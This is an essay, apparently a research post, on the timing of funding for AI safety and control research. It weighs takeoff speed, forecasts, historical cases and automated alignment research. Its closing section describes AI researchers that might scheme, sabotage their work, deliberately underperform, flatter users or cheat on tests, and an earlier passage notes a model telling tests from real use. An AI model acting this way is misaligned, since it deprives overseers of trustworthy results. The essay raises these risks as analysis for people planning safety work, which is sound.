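
### How fast, and who does the work

Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from about human ability to far beyond it. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes a summary that says Yudkowsky meant "weeks or hours rather than years or decades" by "fast." Saved money would be useless on that timescale. Hanson instead described a decade-long economic transition when he restated his view in 2023.

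A decade-long transition of that kind would give real warning. Suppose the world economy's doubling time shrinks by the same percentage each year, from fifteen years to three months (an invented path between Hanson's two endpoints). Growth would pass 15% a year a little under three years in, about seven years before the transition ends. That would be enough time for a four-year research programme but not a ten-year one, though the dangerous systems might appear well before the end.

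Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research, argued in 2022 that takeoff speed also changes who does the work. If takeoff is fast, the people who worried in advance do most of it, because nobody else has time to join in. If it is slow, AI becomes a huge business before it becomes extremely dangerous, and many other people start working on its faults.

Saved money is most likely to be in time if takeoff is slow, but that is also when companies and governments will be spending most heavily on the same problems, so the saver's money will add less. In the multiplication test, a higher chance of being in time comes with more crowding. A commenter on Dai's post concluded that today's few funders should prepare for a fast takeoff, since later, more reluctant funders can handle a slow one. A saver can do much good after a slow takeoff has begun only if those later funders neglect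 some problems, perhaps because weaker systems don't yet show them.

Even a danger that approaches slowly may look harmless until late. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, published a year-by-year story of AI progress up to 2026. In *All of RobinHanson's Comments + Replies*, a collection of his forum comments, Hanson said that he had read the story and couldn't see what in it called for work ahead of time. Kokotajlo replied that the story hadn't reached the catastrophe yet, and that it would probably come in 2027 or 2028. Hanson then objected to this unwritten part, because he doubted that AIs would form a coalition against people. He may be right, but a funder who agreed with Kokotajlo about the ending and still waited for visible harm could expect only a year or two of notice.

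### The forecasts of 2019 and 2026

In 2019, Hanson put human-level AI at least a century off. Christiano, in an interview that Dai quoted, gave a 15% chance that human labour would be obsolete within ten years and a 35% chance within twenty. Hanson called these numbers crazy and said he would happily bet against them. He argued that automation had displaced jobs at a fairly steady rate for at least a century, and that only a huge, foom-like jump in AI progress could change that so soon.

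Hanson also thought AI researchers gave shorter estimates than his because people are overconfident about things they picture abstractly and from far off. In one survey, researchers put the loss of most people's jobs about twice as far away as the point when computers could do almost everything, although the second should lead to the first. Hanson preferred to ask researchers how far their own specialty had come in 20 years. Their answers suggested slow progress, but he noted that this method works only while the field goes on as before.

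Forecasts have since become much shorter. Ord reports in *Broad Timelines* that the average forecast on the prediction site Metaculus fell from about 50 years to about 5 over five years. He also cites the policy researcher Helen Toner's observation that "short" timelines meant 10 to 20 years before ChatGPT, and that many people with "long" timelines now mean that same range.

Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 years to 100. He defines it as AI that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress and is powerful enough to take over the world if it had the wrong aims. Kokotajlo's median is 2030 for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, with an 80% interval from 2027 to some time after 2050. In 2025 Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, had a median of 2045 for the full automation of remote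 work. The most recent forecast is from Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind. On 25 November he put the chance of "minimal" artificial general intelligence (AGI) before 2028 at over 50%, with 65% as a provisional estimate, according to Digg (*Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot*, November 2026). The years are not directly comparable because the forecasts are about different things. For example, "minimal" AGI is a lower bar than AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

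Hanson's estimate of a century now looks much too long. He told AI Impacts that people with long and broad experience of AI research were the best judges of how far there was left to go, and that he would be very surprised to hear one of them say "we're almost there." Legg has worked on the subject for more than two decades and now comes close to saying that. One could object that Legg helped to found an AI company and that the wider profession is less sure. Ord cites surveys of thousands of researchers in 2022 and 2023 whose combined 80% intervals stretched from years to centuries. But those surveys are old for this field, and the estimates shortened by about 30% between the two.

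Some older bets on AI have now been settled, and they are more useful as evidence about warning signs than about who was the better forecaster. In *AI Boom Bet Offers*, a blog post from the early 2010s, Hanson offered 20-1 odds that computer and electronics hardware, then 1.56% of the US economy, would not rise above 5% by 2025. He also bet at 12-1 that labour's share of US income, then 58%, would not fall below 40% by the same year. He was right both times, and neither figure came close to its threshold. Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu also expected AI to take longer than many people thought, but they chose a different kind of sign. According to *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, they offered even odds that no more than one of several milestones would occur by 1 January 2026. These included a score above 80% on every task in MMLU, a test of knowledge across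 many subjects, and a training run on hardware worth $1 billion. Barnett has since congratulated the people who took the other side.

By the end of 2025, a funder watching economic shares for warning would have seen nothing unusual, while one watching test scores would already have been alarmed. Economic shares are reliable but late, because they move only after a technology is in wide use. Test scores move early but can mislead. Hanson recalled that in the 1960s people took skill at chess as the sign that a machine could do anything, but it showed only that the machine could play chess.

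| Claim | Due | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware stays below 5% of the US economy (Hanson) | 2025 | Correct |
| Labour's share stays above 40% (Hanson) | 2025 | Correct |
| At most one of the listed milestones (Barnett and Besiroglu) | 1 January 2026 | Wrong |
| "Minimal AGI" before 2028, over 50%, provisionally 65% (Legg) | End of 2027 | Open |
| Human labour obsolete, 15% (Christiano) | About 2029 | Open |
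| US growth of 15% in one year | End of 2033 | Open |
| Human labour obsolete, 35% (Christiano) | About 2039 | Open |
| Human-level AI at least a century off (Hanson) | About 2119 | Open; events could refute it at any time |

The growth claim comes from *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (August 2026). MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 that US real output per person will rise by at least 15% within a single year by the end of 2033. Andrew Ho and the economist Benjamin Moll staked $240,000 that it won't. MacAskill's side breaks even on average if the chance of such growth is 20%. The result will help settle the argument, but a funder shouldn't wait for it, because by the time output is growing that fast, AI will already be doing much of the economy's work.

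### Writing a rule for ending the wait

The tracking system Hanson was open to in 2019 would need signs to track. When Barnett asked for signposts, Hanson named the share of world income that goes to computer hardware and software and the share of useful tasks that computers do. Another reader asked how large AI research would have to become, relative to the economy, before he stopped treating earlier booms as a guide. He replied that "there isn't a discrete threshold," because comparisons gradually become less relevant. That is a fair point about historical analogies, but a funder still has to pick a number for a sign to know when to stop waiting.

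The number depends on the lead time, which is the time between the decision to spend and AI developers' use of the results. The deadline may also come earlier than the forecast event. Christiano thought that people could permanently lose their chance a year or two before human labour became obsolete, and a funder who agrees should set the deadline that much earlier than the forecast date.

The forecast determines how much more each dollar must achieve later to justify waiting. On Ord's forecast, research with a lead time of three years has about a 90% chance of being ready in time if it starts now, and about 50% if it starts in nine years. Waiting is better only if each dollar achieves more than 1.8 times as much by then, which requires a gain of about 7% a year from returns and learning after subtracting the effect of crowding. That is demanding but far from impossible. On Kokotajlo's forecast,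 research with a lead time of one year has a 90% chance of being ready in time if it starts now and 50% if it starts in three years. Each dollar must then gain the same factor of 1.8 in only three years, or nearly 22% a year. A longer lead time also makes research that starts now less likely to be ready, so the comparison depends on how much waiting lowers the chance of being in time.

A funder also needs a sign that someone can look up. Here is an invented rule for a fund that supports research with a three-year lead time:

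*On 1 March each year, an outside checker looks up the median forecast on a named site, under the definition of AI that the site uses today. If it is below ten years, the fund pays out half its money within twelve months. It pays out everything by the end of 2030 whatever the forecast says.*

If this fund's named site were Metaculus, it would have to start paying at its first check. The threshold is far above the lead time because forecasts can fall faster than time passes. If the Metaculus figure had dropped from 50 years to 5 at an even pace, a funder who planned to start when it reached 20 years would have seen it reach 5 only 20 months later.

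A funder's rule needs a definition chosen as carefully as its number. In 2016 Hanson offered 50-1 odds against "full human level common sense AI" by 23 July 2026. The other party accepted, and they discussed a judge but set no test because Hanson expected the answer to be clear. The date has now passed, and Ord describes it as already debatable whether AGI exists. A piece in *Nature* in February 2026 argued that it does, while Ord sets the bar somewhat higher. A funder whose rule used a phrase like "common sense" would now be arguing about what it meant.

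Grant applicants gain if the alarm goes off, and staff who manage the savings may gain if it doesn't, so neither group should decide whether it has. The best checker is probably someone who knows the subject well and whose income doesn't depend on the answer. The fund can pay that person the same fee either way.

### When next year always looks better

A funder can nearly always say truthfully that it will know more next year, so that reason can justify waiting forever. Suppose, for illustration, that returns and learning add 10% a year to what a dollar achieves, and that the opportunity to help has a 5% chance of closing each year. Waiting one year then multiplies the expected value of the money by 1.10 × 0.95, or 1.045, so waiting looks better than spending. The same calculation applies every year. After 30 years, the expected value is 3.7 times what it was at the start, but there is only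 a 21% chance that the money can still help at all. A fund that follows this reasoning every year never spends its money and so never helps anyone, even though each delay looks like an improvement.

It is a mistake to compare spending today only with spending a year from now, instead of comparing complete plans that each end in a payment. Assuming constant rates also hides the problem, because people learn the most useful things first, and at some point another year of watching adds little.

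Ord makes a stronger objection to waiting for clarity about dates. He expects us to remain uncertain about when AI will transform the world until the change is upon us, when only the bluntest responses will be left. A funder who waits can still learn about AI systems, as Hanson says, and may learn which research is worth paying for. But uncertainty about timing is a poor reason to postpone funding, because it will probably last until it is too late to act.

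A funder can avoid putting off spending indefinitely by keeping a record. Each year, before deciding to wait, the funder writes down what it expects to learn in the coming year and which grant that would change. A year later, someone compares the note with what happened. If the funder learned a great deal but changed no decisions, the information wasn't worth waiting for. Two such years in a row would be a good reason to start spending.

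The funder can also test the rule on the past by checking whether it would have released any money between 2019 and 2026, while forecasts shortened from decades to years. If not, the funder should be able to describe a plausible future in which the rule would release money early enough.

A funder who replaces a sign after it appears is harder to judge. The funder may have learned that the sign was a poor test, as people rightly concluded about chess and general intelligence, or may just be putting off the decision. One safeguard is to let the funder change the sign but not the final date. In the invented rule above, the staff could replace the forecasting site every year but would still have to pay out everything by the end of 2030.

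## Sorting research by when it is best done

A funder can support different kinds of control research at different times. A test of one model's faults and a course for young researchers, for example, don't gain equally from early money. In July 2014, Ord proposed a way to sort such work in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*. The essay covers every danger that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, with AI as one example.

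### Ord's five effects

One effect, which Ord calls nearsightedness, favours working late. The further off a problem is, the harder it is to tell what form it will take, and the more likely people are to work on the wrong thing. Someone who spends a decade on making self-improving AI safer may find out afterwards that a different risk was more pressing, that policy was the better approach, or that ordinary AI researchers would have done the same work anyway. Even a careful researcher could make these mistakes, but working later would make them less likely.

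The other four effects favour working early.

- **Course setting** is working out which direction to take. A movement that trains the wrong specialists wastes more the longer it goes on.
- **Self-improvement** is any lasting gain in what a person or organisation can do, provided it costs little to keep up. A degree is worth more at 20 than at 60 because there are more years in which to use it.
- **Growth** is work that brings in more workers or money later. Ord thought an hour spent early on building a movement could well produce a hundred hours of later work, though growth slows once the people who are easiest to persuade have joined, and a movement that grows too fast may lose its values or collapse.
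- **Serial depth** is the number of steps that people must take one after another. Builders can't start on one storey of a skyscraper until the storey below is standing.

Ord was least sure about serial depth. The business examples he knew of suggested that it mattered over a couple of years at most.

Ord guessed that specific research done in 2014 could easily be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later, and that work on growth or steering could be worth ten times as much. If both guesses measure value the same way, an hour of recruiting in 2014 could have been worth more than a hundred hours of technical work that year. Ord did allow for some early technical research, but he valued its results less than its use in finding out whether a danger was credible, winning academic respect or keeping a movement going.

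### When only a few years remain

These guesses depend on when human-level AI is expected. Ord relied on a survey of 174 experts, whose median year for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among the leading researchers. He therefore assumed that most of the risk was 25 to 35 years away. Many forecasts now put human-level AI much sooner.

A tenfold gain in usefulness over 30 years is about 8% a year. The table below applies that rate to shorter periods. It also includes a hypothetical training scheme, in which a researcher gives up one year of work to train two people, who start two years from now.

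| Years until human-level AI | Value of specific research now, compared with the same work at the end | Researcher-years gained from one year of training others |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 56 |
| 10 | 46% | 16 |
| 5 | 68% | 6 |
| 3 | 79% | 2 |

With 30 years left before human-level AI, training is far better than research. With three years left, it is barely better, and if developers need a year to put results into use, the gain from training falls to zero. Specific research loses only about a fifth of its value if it is done three years early. Ord's reasoning therefore supports direct technical work now for anyone who expects human-level AI in a few years. He expected career advice to shift from building the movement to specialist work, but over several decades.

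The weak point of this calculation is its assumption of a steady 8%. If developers settle the design of the most dangerous systems only in the last year or two, most of the learning will come then, and specific work done now may still be worth a tenth of later work. That is close to Hanson's position. A funder therefore needs to estimate both when the last systems before human-level AI will arrive and how much they will resemble today's.

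### Aiming at early AI

In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Owen Cotton-Barratt (2015) considered what to do when nobody knows when AI will arrive. If it comes early, only the people already working on making it safe can help, so each of them supplies a larger share of the total effort than if it comes late and many others have had time to contribute. Early AI may therefore deserve more attention than its probability alone would justify.

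Let S be the case in which human-level AI arrives within 20 years, and L the case in which it arrives 20 to 70 years from now. The value of a little extra work aimed at S, relative to L, is

v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S)

where p is the probability of each case, n is how relevant today's work would be to it, and r is the total effort that people will have put in by the time they need a solution. Effort counts against a case because Cotton-Barratt assumed that nobody knows how hard the problem is, even to within a factor of ten or a hundred. Doubling the effort then adds about the same chance of success whether it goes from 100 researcher-years to 200 or from 1,000 to 2,000, so a single extra year adds less as the total grows.

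Cotton-Barratt collected guesses from a few researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The medians were 0.22 for probability, 1.5 for relevance and 10 for effort, which multiply to 3.3. By these estimates, extra work aimed at early AI was about three times as valuable as extra work aimed at later AI, even though the researchers thought early AI was less than a quarter as likely.

A second model assumes that work attracts more work, so that a 1% boost today is still a 1% boost when the solution is due. The comparison then depends on how much work people have already done on each case. The medians gave 0.22 × 3, or 0.66, which favored work aimed at late AI. Cotton-Barratt thought the truth lay between the two models and weakly concluded that the field should do more about early AI. A weak conclusion is appropriate, because the lowest guesses for the first model multiply to 0.12 and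 the highest to 153.

More than half of those 20 years have now passed, so a funder would have to choose a new cutoff between early and late. Suppose, with invented figures, that there is a 25% chance of human-level AI within five years and a 75% chance of it later, and that today's work is still 1.5 times as relevant to the early case as to the late one. The first two terms then multiply to 0.5, so aiming at the early case is better if the late case will receive more than twice as much effort in total, which seems very likely. Crowding is also a reason not to save, since saved money can help only if AI comes late, when more total effort will have gone into the problem.

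### Total effort or time

Serial depth was only a footnote to Ord's argument, but it became the main point of disagreement in the comments on Wei Dai's 2019 post *Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk*. Hanson wrote there that "solving problems is mostly a matter of total resources devoted, not time devoted." He accepted that some problems take a certain amount of time whatever the resources, but didn't think this was one of them. Another commenter compared alignment to inventing general relativity, arguing that fifty mediocre physicists could not have replaced Einstein and that fifty Einsteins would not have finished fifty times sooner.

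Nate Soares, former head of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has made the most specific case that some research needs time as well as money. In his toy model, aligning an advanced AI takes 1,000 person-years. Researchers can do 900 of them in parallel, in five-year pieces. The other 100 are four 25-year pieces that money can't shorten. If wealthy funders arrive with only ten years left, they can pay for all 900 parallel person-years and still fail. Soares expects the slow pieces to be theoretical, because a field often has to train a new generation in slightly wrong concepts before someone finds better ones.

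The slow pieces are cheap only if the funder can find the right four people to do them. If each person has a 10% chance of getting a piece right, the funder needs about 22 people on each piece for a 90% chance of success on that piece, and the total rises to 2,200 person-years.

The case for starting the slow parts of the research now also depends on whether 25 years remain. The chance that they do is roughly one in three on Ord's latest forecast and roughly one in ten on Daniel Kokotajlo's. If they don't, starting the slow parts today is as useless as starting them later. The need to do many steps in sequence was therefore a stronger reason to start in 2000 than it is now.

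Research that must be done one step after another can still be done quickly, though both sides tend to treat it as slow. As an invented example, suppose each research team makes a breakthrough once every 50 years on average, at unpredictable times. Five teams working for 20 years and 20 teams working for five years have the same chance of at least one breakthrough, 86%. If the problem needs two breakthroughs, and work on the second can't start until the first is made, the chance is 59% for both programmes. Hanson is right in this case, even though the steps come in order. But if the first breakthrough is followed by a four-year pause, while people absorb it and teach it to their students, the chance falls to 48% for the 20-year programme and 6% for the five-year one.

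The dispute is therefore about whether each step takes a minimum amount of time that money can't reduce. One commenter on Dai's post guessed from experience with software that output equals time multiplied by the logarithm of the number of programmers. By that rule, work that takes ten people 20 years would take 10,000 people five years. Someone else pointed out that the rule wouldn't apply to small independent teams looking for a single breakthrough.

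The most useful evidence would come from fields where funding suddenly rose. Historians could list the results that depended on earlier ones and measure the gaps between them. Gaps that shrank as the money came in would support Hanson's view, while unchanged gaps would support Soares's. A commenter in the 2019 thread noted that a thousandfold increase in scientific resources hasn't made science a thousand times faster. This could be because the easy discoveries are gone, a few gifted people do most of the important work, or researchers in large fields struggle to coordinate. If progress is limited by the number of gifted people, Dai's point that a donor can't save up talent is a reason to fund them now.

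### Evidence from team size

Research on team size bears on the idea, from the comparison with Einstein, that numbers can't replace an exceptional individual. Wu, Wang and Evans (2017), in *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It*, examined more than 50 million papers, patents and software projects. They used later citations to score how disruptive each work was. A work counts as disruptive if later authors cite it without citing its sources, and as developing old ideas if they cite both. Between teams of one and teams of fifty, the disruption score fell by 70% for papers, 30% for patents and 50% for software. About two-thirds of the effect remained when they compared work by the same scientists in teams of different sizes.

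That seemed to favour small, early grants over a large late push. Huang and Xie (2026), in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, now argue that most of the result for papers comes from the way the score works. The score is

(F − B) / (F + B + R)

where F is the number of later papers that cite only the work itself, B the number that cite both the work and at least one of its sources, and R the number that cite only its sources. A long reference list gives later authors more chances to cite one of those sources, which moves papers from F to B and also raises R. In an invented example, a paper with F = 10, B = 5 and R = 5 scores 0.25. If it had listed more references, the counts might have been 7, 8 and 15, for a score of −0.03, although its contents were no less original. Large teams cite more references.

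When Huang and Xie randomly deleted references until teams of every size had similar lists, disruption rose with team size. It also rose on a new measure that compares a paper with one of its references at a time and was better than the old measure at identifying prizewinning work. Papers that won a Nobel Prize had 6.45 authors on average, compared with 2.22 for similar papers from the same fields and decades.

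The new analysis is more convincing on papers, because the old score falls as reference lists get longer, even in randomised networks that contain no real disruption. The new analysis doesn't cover patents or software. It removes one reason to think that a large, late effort would produce only minor improvements. Neither analysis measures how long the research took, so Soares's pause between steps remains untested.

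Wu and colleagues also found that small teams with grants from major government agencies were no more disruptive than large ones. They used the disputed score, so the finding may not hold up. If it does, funders can't get disruptive research just by paying small teams.

### What has lasted from before 2020

Three lines of control research are old enough to show how well early work keeps.

One example is learning from human preferences. In 2017 Paul Christiano and five co-authors, including Dario Amodei and Shane Legg, published a method for training a system when nobody can write down the goal. People compare pairs of the system's attempts, a second model learns to predict which they will prefer, and the system then trains to score well on those predictions. The team tested the method on Atari games and simulated robots. By 2019 a team that included Christiano and Amodei had applied it to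 language models. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a survey of the subject, it was central to InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT.

Companies still use this kind of data. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) lists preference data among the training material for Claude Opus 5, and Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) lists human-preference data for the Gemini 3 Pro family. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 mentions paid workers who choose between answers. The 2017 work has therefore stayed useful for nine years, even though the kind of system people worry about has changed completely. This counts against Hanson's view that useful work begins once people can see the actual systems.

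There are two reasons for caution. First, a model that follows people's preferences is also a better product, so companies would probably have found the method themselves before long, and Ord counts work that "would have been done anyway" as wasted. Second, the method is far from a complete solution. Researchers are still trying to stop models from earning high scores without doing what people wanted. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026), which cites the 2017 work, addresses this problem.

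MIRI's agent foundations research has had a very different history. It seeks a mathematical theory of how an ideal agent should reason and choose, in the hope that people could then reliably aim a powerful AI at a goal. No section of the Sonnet 5 system card is about such a theory. The research's most lasting idea is probably corrigibility, the property of letting people correct or shut down a system. MIRI researchers wrote about it in 2015, and alignment researchers still discuss it. MIRI has since turned mainly to policy and public communication.

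Hanson would expect this result from abstract work without real systems to study. Soares would expect it too, because a 25-year research project begun in the 2010s would not be finished yet. Soares guessed that the work would fail but still wanted more people to try it. A funder trying to tell a slow success from a failure has to look for signs of progress, such as later researchers needing the early theorems for their own work.

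Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network, falls between the other two. Before 2020 researchers worked mostly on image networks. Their aim and skills carried over to language models, but they have had to build new tools. Anthropic found from Sonnet 5's internal representations that the model can largely distinguish tests from real use, and another Anthropic system card describes large-scale monitoring of a model's internal activity during training. Early funding would have been more valuable for the people it trained than for the first tools they built.

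### Szilárd and Asilomar

Nine years is a short record, so people have looked further back for examples of early action against a new technology. The best-known example is the physicist Leó Szilárd. MIRI's *New report* (2015) summarises a study of him by Katja Grace. Szilárd foresaw the nuclear chain reaction and secretly patented it in 1934, 11 years before the first bomb. It is unclear whether he wanted to hide the idea or to interest the military in it, but the patent neither kept it hidden nor attracted military interest.

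Szilárd had more success when he asked other physicists to withhold sensitive results, until Frédéric Joliot-Curie declined and published a paper that led several powers to start weapons programmes. The secrecy probably slowed the German project somewhat, but that project fell far behind for other reasons. In 1939 Szilárd and Einstein alerted President Roosevelt, who set up a committee, but it doesn't seem to have caused the American programme to speed up later. Szilárd's forecasts were excellent, but his early actions achieved little, partly because one colleague who disagreed could undo much of his work.

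The conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 is the usual example of success. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015) recounts how Paul Berg's group at Stanford joined DNA from a cancer-causing virus to DNA from a common gut bacterium in 1972. Berg gave up the plan to put the combined DNA back into living bacteria after another scientist raised concerns. In 1974 a committee that Berg chaired called for a voluntary halt to some experiments, and scientists everywhere observed it. Participants at the conference ended the halt and wrote safety rules, which the US National Institutes of Health made a condition of funding.

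The Asilomar conference shows that scientists can act together before an accident, but it is a poor test of acting decades ahead because the technology already existed and the feared dangers were immediate. Those dangers turned out to be practically nonexistent, according to MIRI's *New report* (2015) on the conference, and without them most of the precautions would have been useless. The exception was better physical containment in laboratories, which two of the scientists Grace cites considered one of the most important results. This fits Ord's view that general-purpose work stays useful even if a forecast is wrong.

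Rick Korzekwa searched more widely for AI Impacts' *Preliminary survey of prescient actions* (2020), spending about half an hour on each of 20 leads, but found few better cases. He scored cases by how closely they resemble early work on AI, giving high scores to actions that people took long in advance, against a new and severe threat, with little scientific support or feedback. Szilárd scored 7.24 out of 10, Asilomar 5.7, and the best new case, Alexander Fleming's 1945 warning about antibiotic resistance, 7.11. The scores don't measure whether the actions worked.

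Korzekwa found that people had enough feedback to help them prepare, even in cases that at first seemed to offer very little. The Swiss, for example, could prepare their mountain defences by watching other countries fight. Either people who prepare early can usually find some way to test their ideas, or AI is an unusual problem. Learning from preferences fits the first, more hopeful possibility, since researchers could try it on weak systems before stronger ones.

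These cases can't show how often early action works. Carl Shulman, commenting on JonahS's *Can we know what to do about AI?* (2013), pointed out that many such cases are famous because somebody was right or had a large effect. He called the ratio of successes to failures in such a list "almost meaningless," though he thought the differences between them could still teach something. If 10 out of 100 early efforts succeed, and historians remember nine of the successes and nine of the failures, the success rate will look like 50% instead of 10%. The rate can also look too low, because a disaster that somebody quietly prevented is easily forgotten.

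The three lines of AI research have the same problem because they are among the best known. A fair count would require listing every control project that funders supported in a given year, such as 2016, and checking what became of each. Until somebody does that, the history is most useful in the way that Ord (2022) recommends for the atomic bomb, as an account of what happened to others in a similar situation.

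The table below sorts types of work by how well they keep and how long they take. Most of the entries are rough judgements.

| Type of work | How well it keeps | How long it takes | When to pay for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding one model's faults | Badly, since the next model may not share them | Weeks or months | Around that model's release |
| Safeguards for a design nobody has settled | Badly if the guess about the design is wrong | Unknown until the design is | Later, from savings |
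| Deciding which dangers to work on | Until the evidence changes | Months | Now, and again every year or two |
| Training researchers | As long as they stay in the field | About two years before they are useful | Now, unless AI is about three years away or less |
| Training methods that people can test on weaker systems | Well; nine years so far for learning from preferences | Five years from the 2017 paper to InstructGPT | Now |
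| Tools for seeing inside models | The skills keep better than the tools | Several years | Now, on current systems |
| Mathematical theory of agents | Unknown | Possibly decades | Now, in case AI comes late |
| General laboratory safety | Well, whichever danger is real | A year or two | Now |

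## Leaving the research to later AI systems

Hanson wanted to wait until people knew more. A newer argument for waiting is that AI systems may soon do research better and more cheaply than people. If so, a year of human work on control problems may add little to what those systems could produce in a week, and a funder might do better to keep the money until then. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of drug discovery. If AI is about to dramatically speed up the search for new drugs, money spent on searching without it makes a difference only until the AI arrives, and later discoveries far outweigh the early ones.

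Hanson's argument gets weaker as advanced AI gets closer, because less time is left to learn. The newer argument can get stronger, because the funder has to wait only a few years for the AI researchers. In the near case of the multiplication test, two years of waiting made each dollar 1.5 times as useful, and the funder did better to spend now. If cheap AI researchers made each dollar ten times as useful instead, the product would rise from about 0.6 to about 4, and the funder should save. But that calculation assumes that the AI systems do honest work, that people can tell good results from bad ones, and that enough time remains to use them.

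### How much of the work AI already does

Anthropic has published the most direct estimate of AI's role in AI research. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026), the company estimated that its model Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised the work, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

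How much AI speeds up research depends on how much of the work is left for people. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people took as long as before to do the rest, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. At 50% it would go twice as fast, and at 90% ten times. Most of the gain therefore comes when AI takes over the last few tasks that people still do. A funder who waits for very cheap research may get it suddenly and then have little time to use it.

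METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied internal data and interviewed staff for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised it. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speedup, mainly by helping human researchers. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

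It is also unclear how much more the work will speed up as AI gets better at it. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that overall AI progress would double if researchers worked about five times as fast. It interprets a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, as implying that they would need to work around eight times as fast, and a statement by Anthropic as implying about forty. The figures differ so much partly because research also needs computing power and time for experiments, and nobody is sure to what extent working faster can make up for a shortage of either.

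AI's research judgement is improving too. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal test in which Claude had to choose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude matched the human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. In March 2024 an earlier Claude model could handle tasks that take a person about four minutes. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, METR found that Claude Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours, close to the limit of what METR could measure.

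These figures mostly describe work that makes AI more capable. They make it likely that AI will soon do a lot of control research too, but they don't show that the results will be good, since AI learns well-specified tasks most easily.

### Adding and multiplying

Whether today's research still matters once AI does most of the work depends on how human and AI research combine. Gietelink Oldenziel (2025) contrasts two simple models in *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research*. In the additive model, solving the problem takes a certain amount of research, and people do some of it while AI does the rest. In the multiplicative model, people increasingly direct and judge what AI produces, so the better they understand the subject, the more useful work they get from the AI.

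In a hypothetical case, people do 300 researcher-years of control research over the next three years, and AI systems then do the equivalent of 10,000 more before the deadline. A funder can pay for another 300 researcher-years now, or save the money and buy the equivalent of 3,000 from AI systems later, at a tenth of the price.

All the AI research counts in the additive picture, but in the multiplicative picture it counts only if people can direct and check it. They can direct and check 20% of the AI research if the funder saves the money, and 30% if the funder pays for more human research first.

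| Funder's choice | Useful research if work adds | Useful research if early work multiplies |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10,300 | 2,300 |
| Pay for human research now | 10,600 | 3,600 |
| Save and buy AI research later | 13,300 | 2,900 |

If the contributions of early and later research add together, saving is much better, because the early work adds less than 3% to the total. If they multiply, the same early work raises the total by more than half, and saving adds only about half as much as spending does. Saving would be better even then if AI research were more than about 22 times cheaper than human research, which is quite possible.

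Some evidence supports the multiplicative picture. In *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), Anthropic analysed about 400,000 sessions with its coding tool between October 2025 and April 2026. In a typical session, people made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. The more expertise a person had in the subject, the more work Claude did for each instruction. But experts may bring different tasks, and more work per instruction is not necessarily better work. If Claude keeps improving at choosing the next step, human direction may also stop multiplying the work AI does within a few years.

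People who replied to Gietelink Oldenziel disagreed about which early work would most increase later research output. One argued that studying a problem in order to supervise AI researchers helps less than working on scalable oversight, meaning methods for monitoring and checking AI systems that are hard for people to check unaided. The commenter doubted that a shortage of expert supervisors would hold research back for long, but thought that a lack of safe ways to use the strongest models could, and that better oversight would help researchers working on every problem.

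Another participant objected that nobody can scientifically measure the chance that a given model causes a catastrophe, so nobody can show that better oversight makes a stronger model as safe to use as a weaker one. The first commenter suggested asking whether a company's safety team is as worried about using the stronger model with better oversight as about using the weaker one. That test is workable but crude, and a team under pressure to release a model may persuade itself that it isn't worried. Still, the case for oversight research seems stronger for a funder who expects AI systems to be doing research soon, because people may not dare to use those systems without better oversight.

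### Whether people could check the results

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave the fullest analysis of automated alignment research in a 2025 essay. His goal is an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), an idea he takes from the alignment researcher Jan Leike. This is an AI that can safely do all the thinking involved in alignment research at least as well as the top human experts, though people might still need to supervise it.

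Carlsmith used to judge how hard alignment was by asking whether people could work out, on their own, how to build a safe superintelligence. He now thinks that was the wrong question, because people may only need to build an alignment MVP, an AI they can trust to help with the rest of the research. This is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, and people might manage it even if they couldn't build an aligned superintelligence on their own. If he is right, early funders only have to pay for enough research to get trustworthy AI researchers, which can do the rest.

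Carlsmith expects that any AI able to escape human control would also be able to do alignment research at the level of top experts. Somebody will therefore probably have systems capable of this research for at least a while before disaster becomes possible. Getting them to do the work properly is the harder problem. An AI might be scheming (secretly seeking power for itself) and so sabotage its research or deliberately underperform. An AI with no such plan could still flatter its users, cheat on the tests they set, or produce work that nobody knows how to judge. The field is also young, with few experts and few examples of good work to train on.

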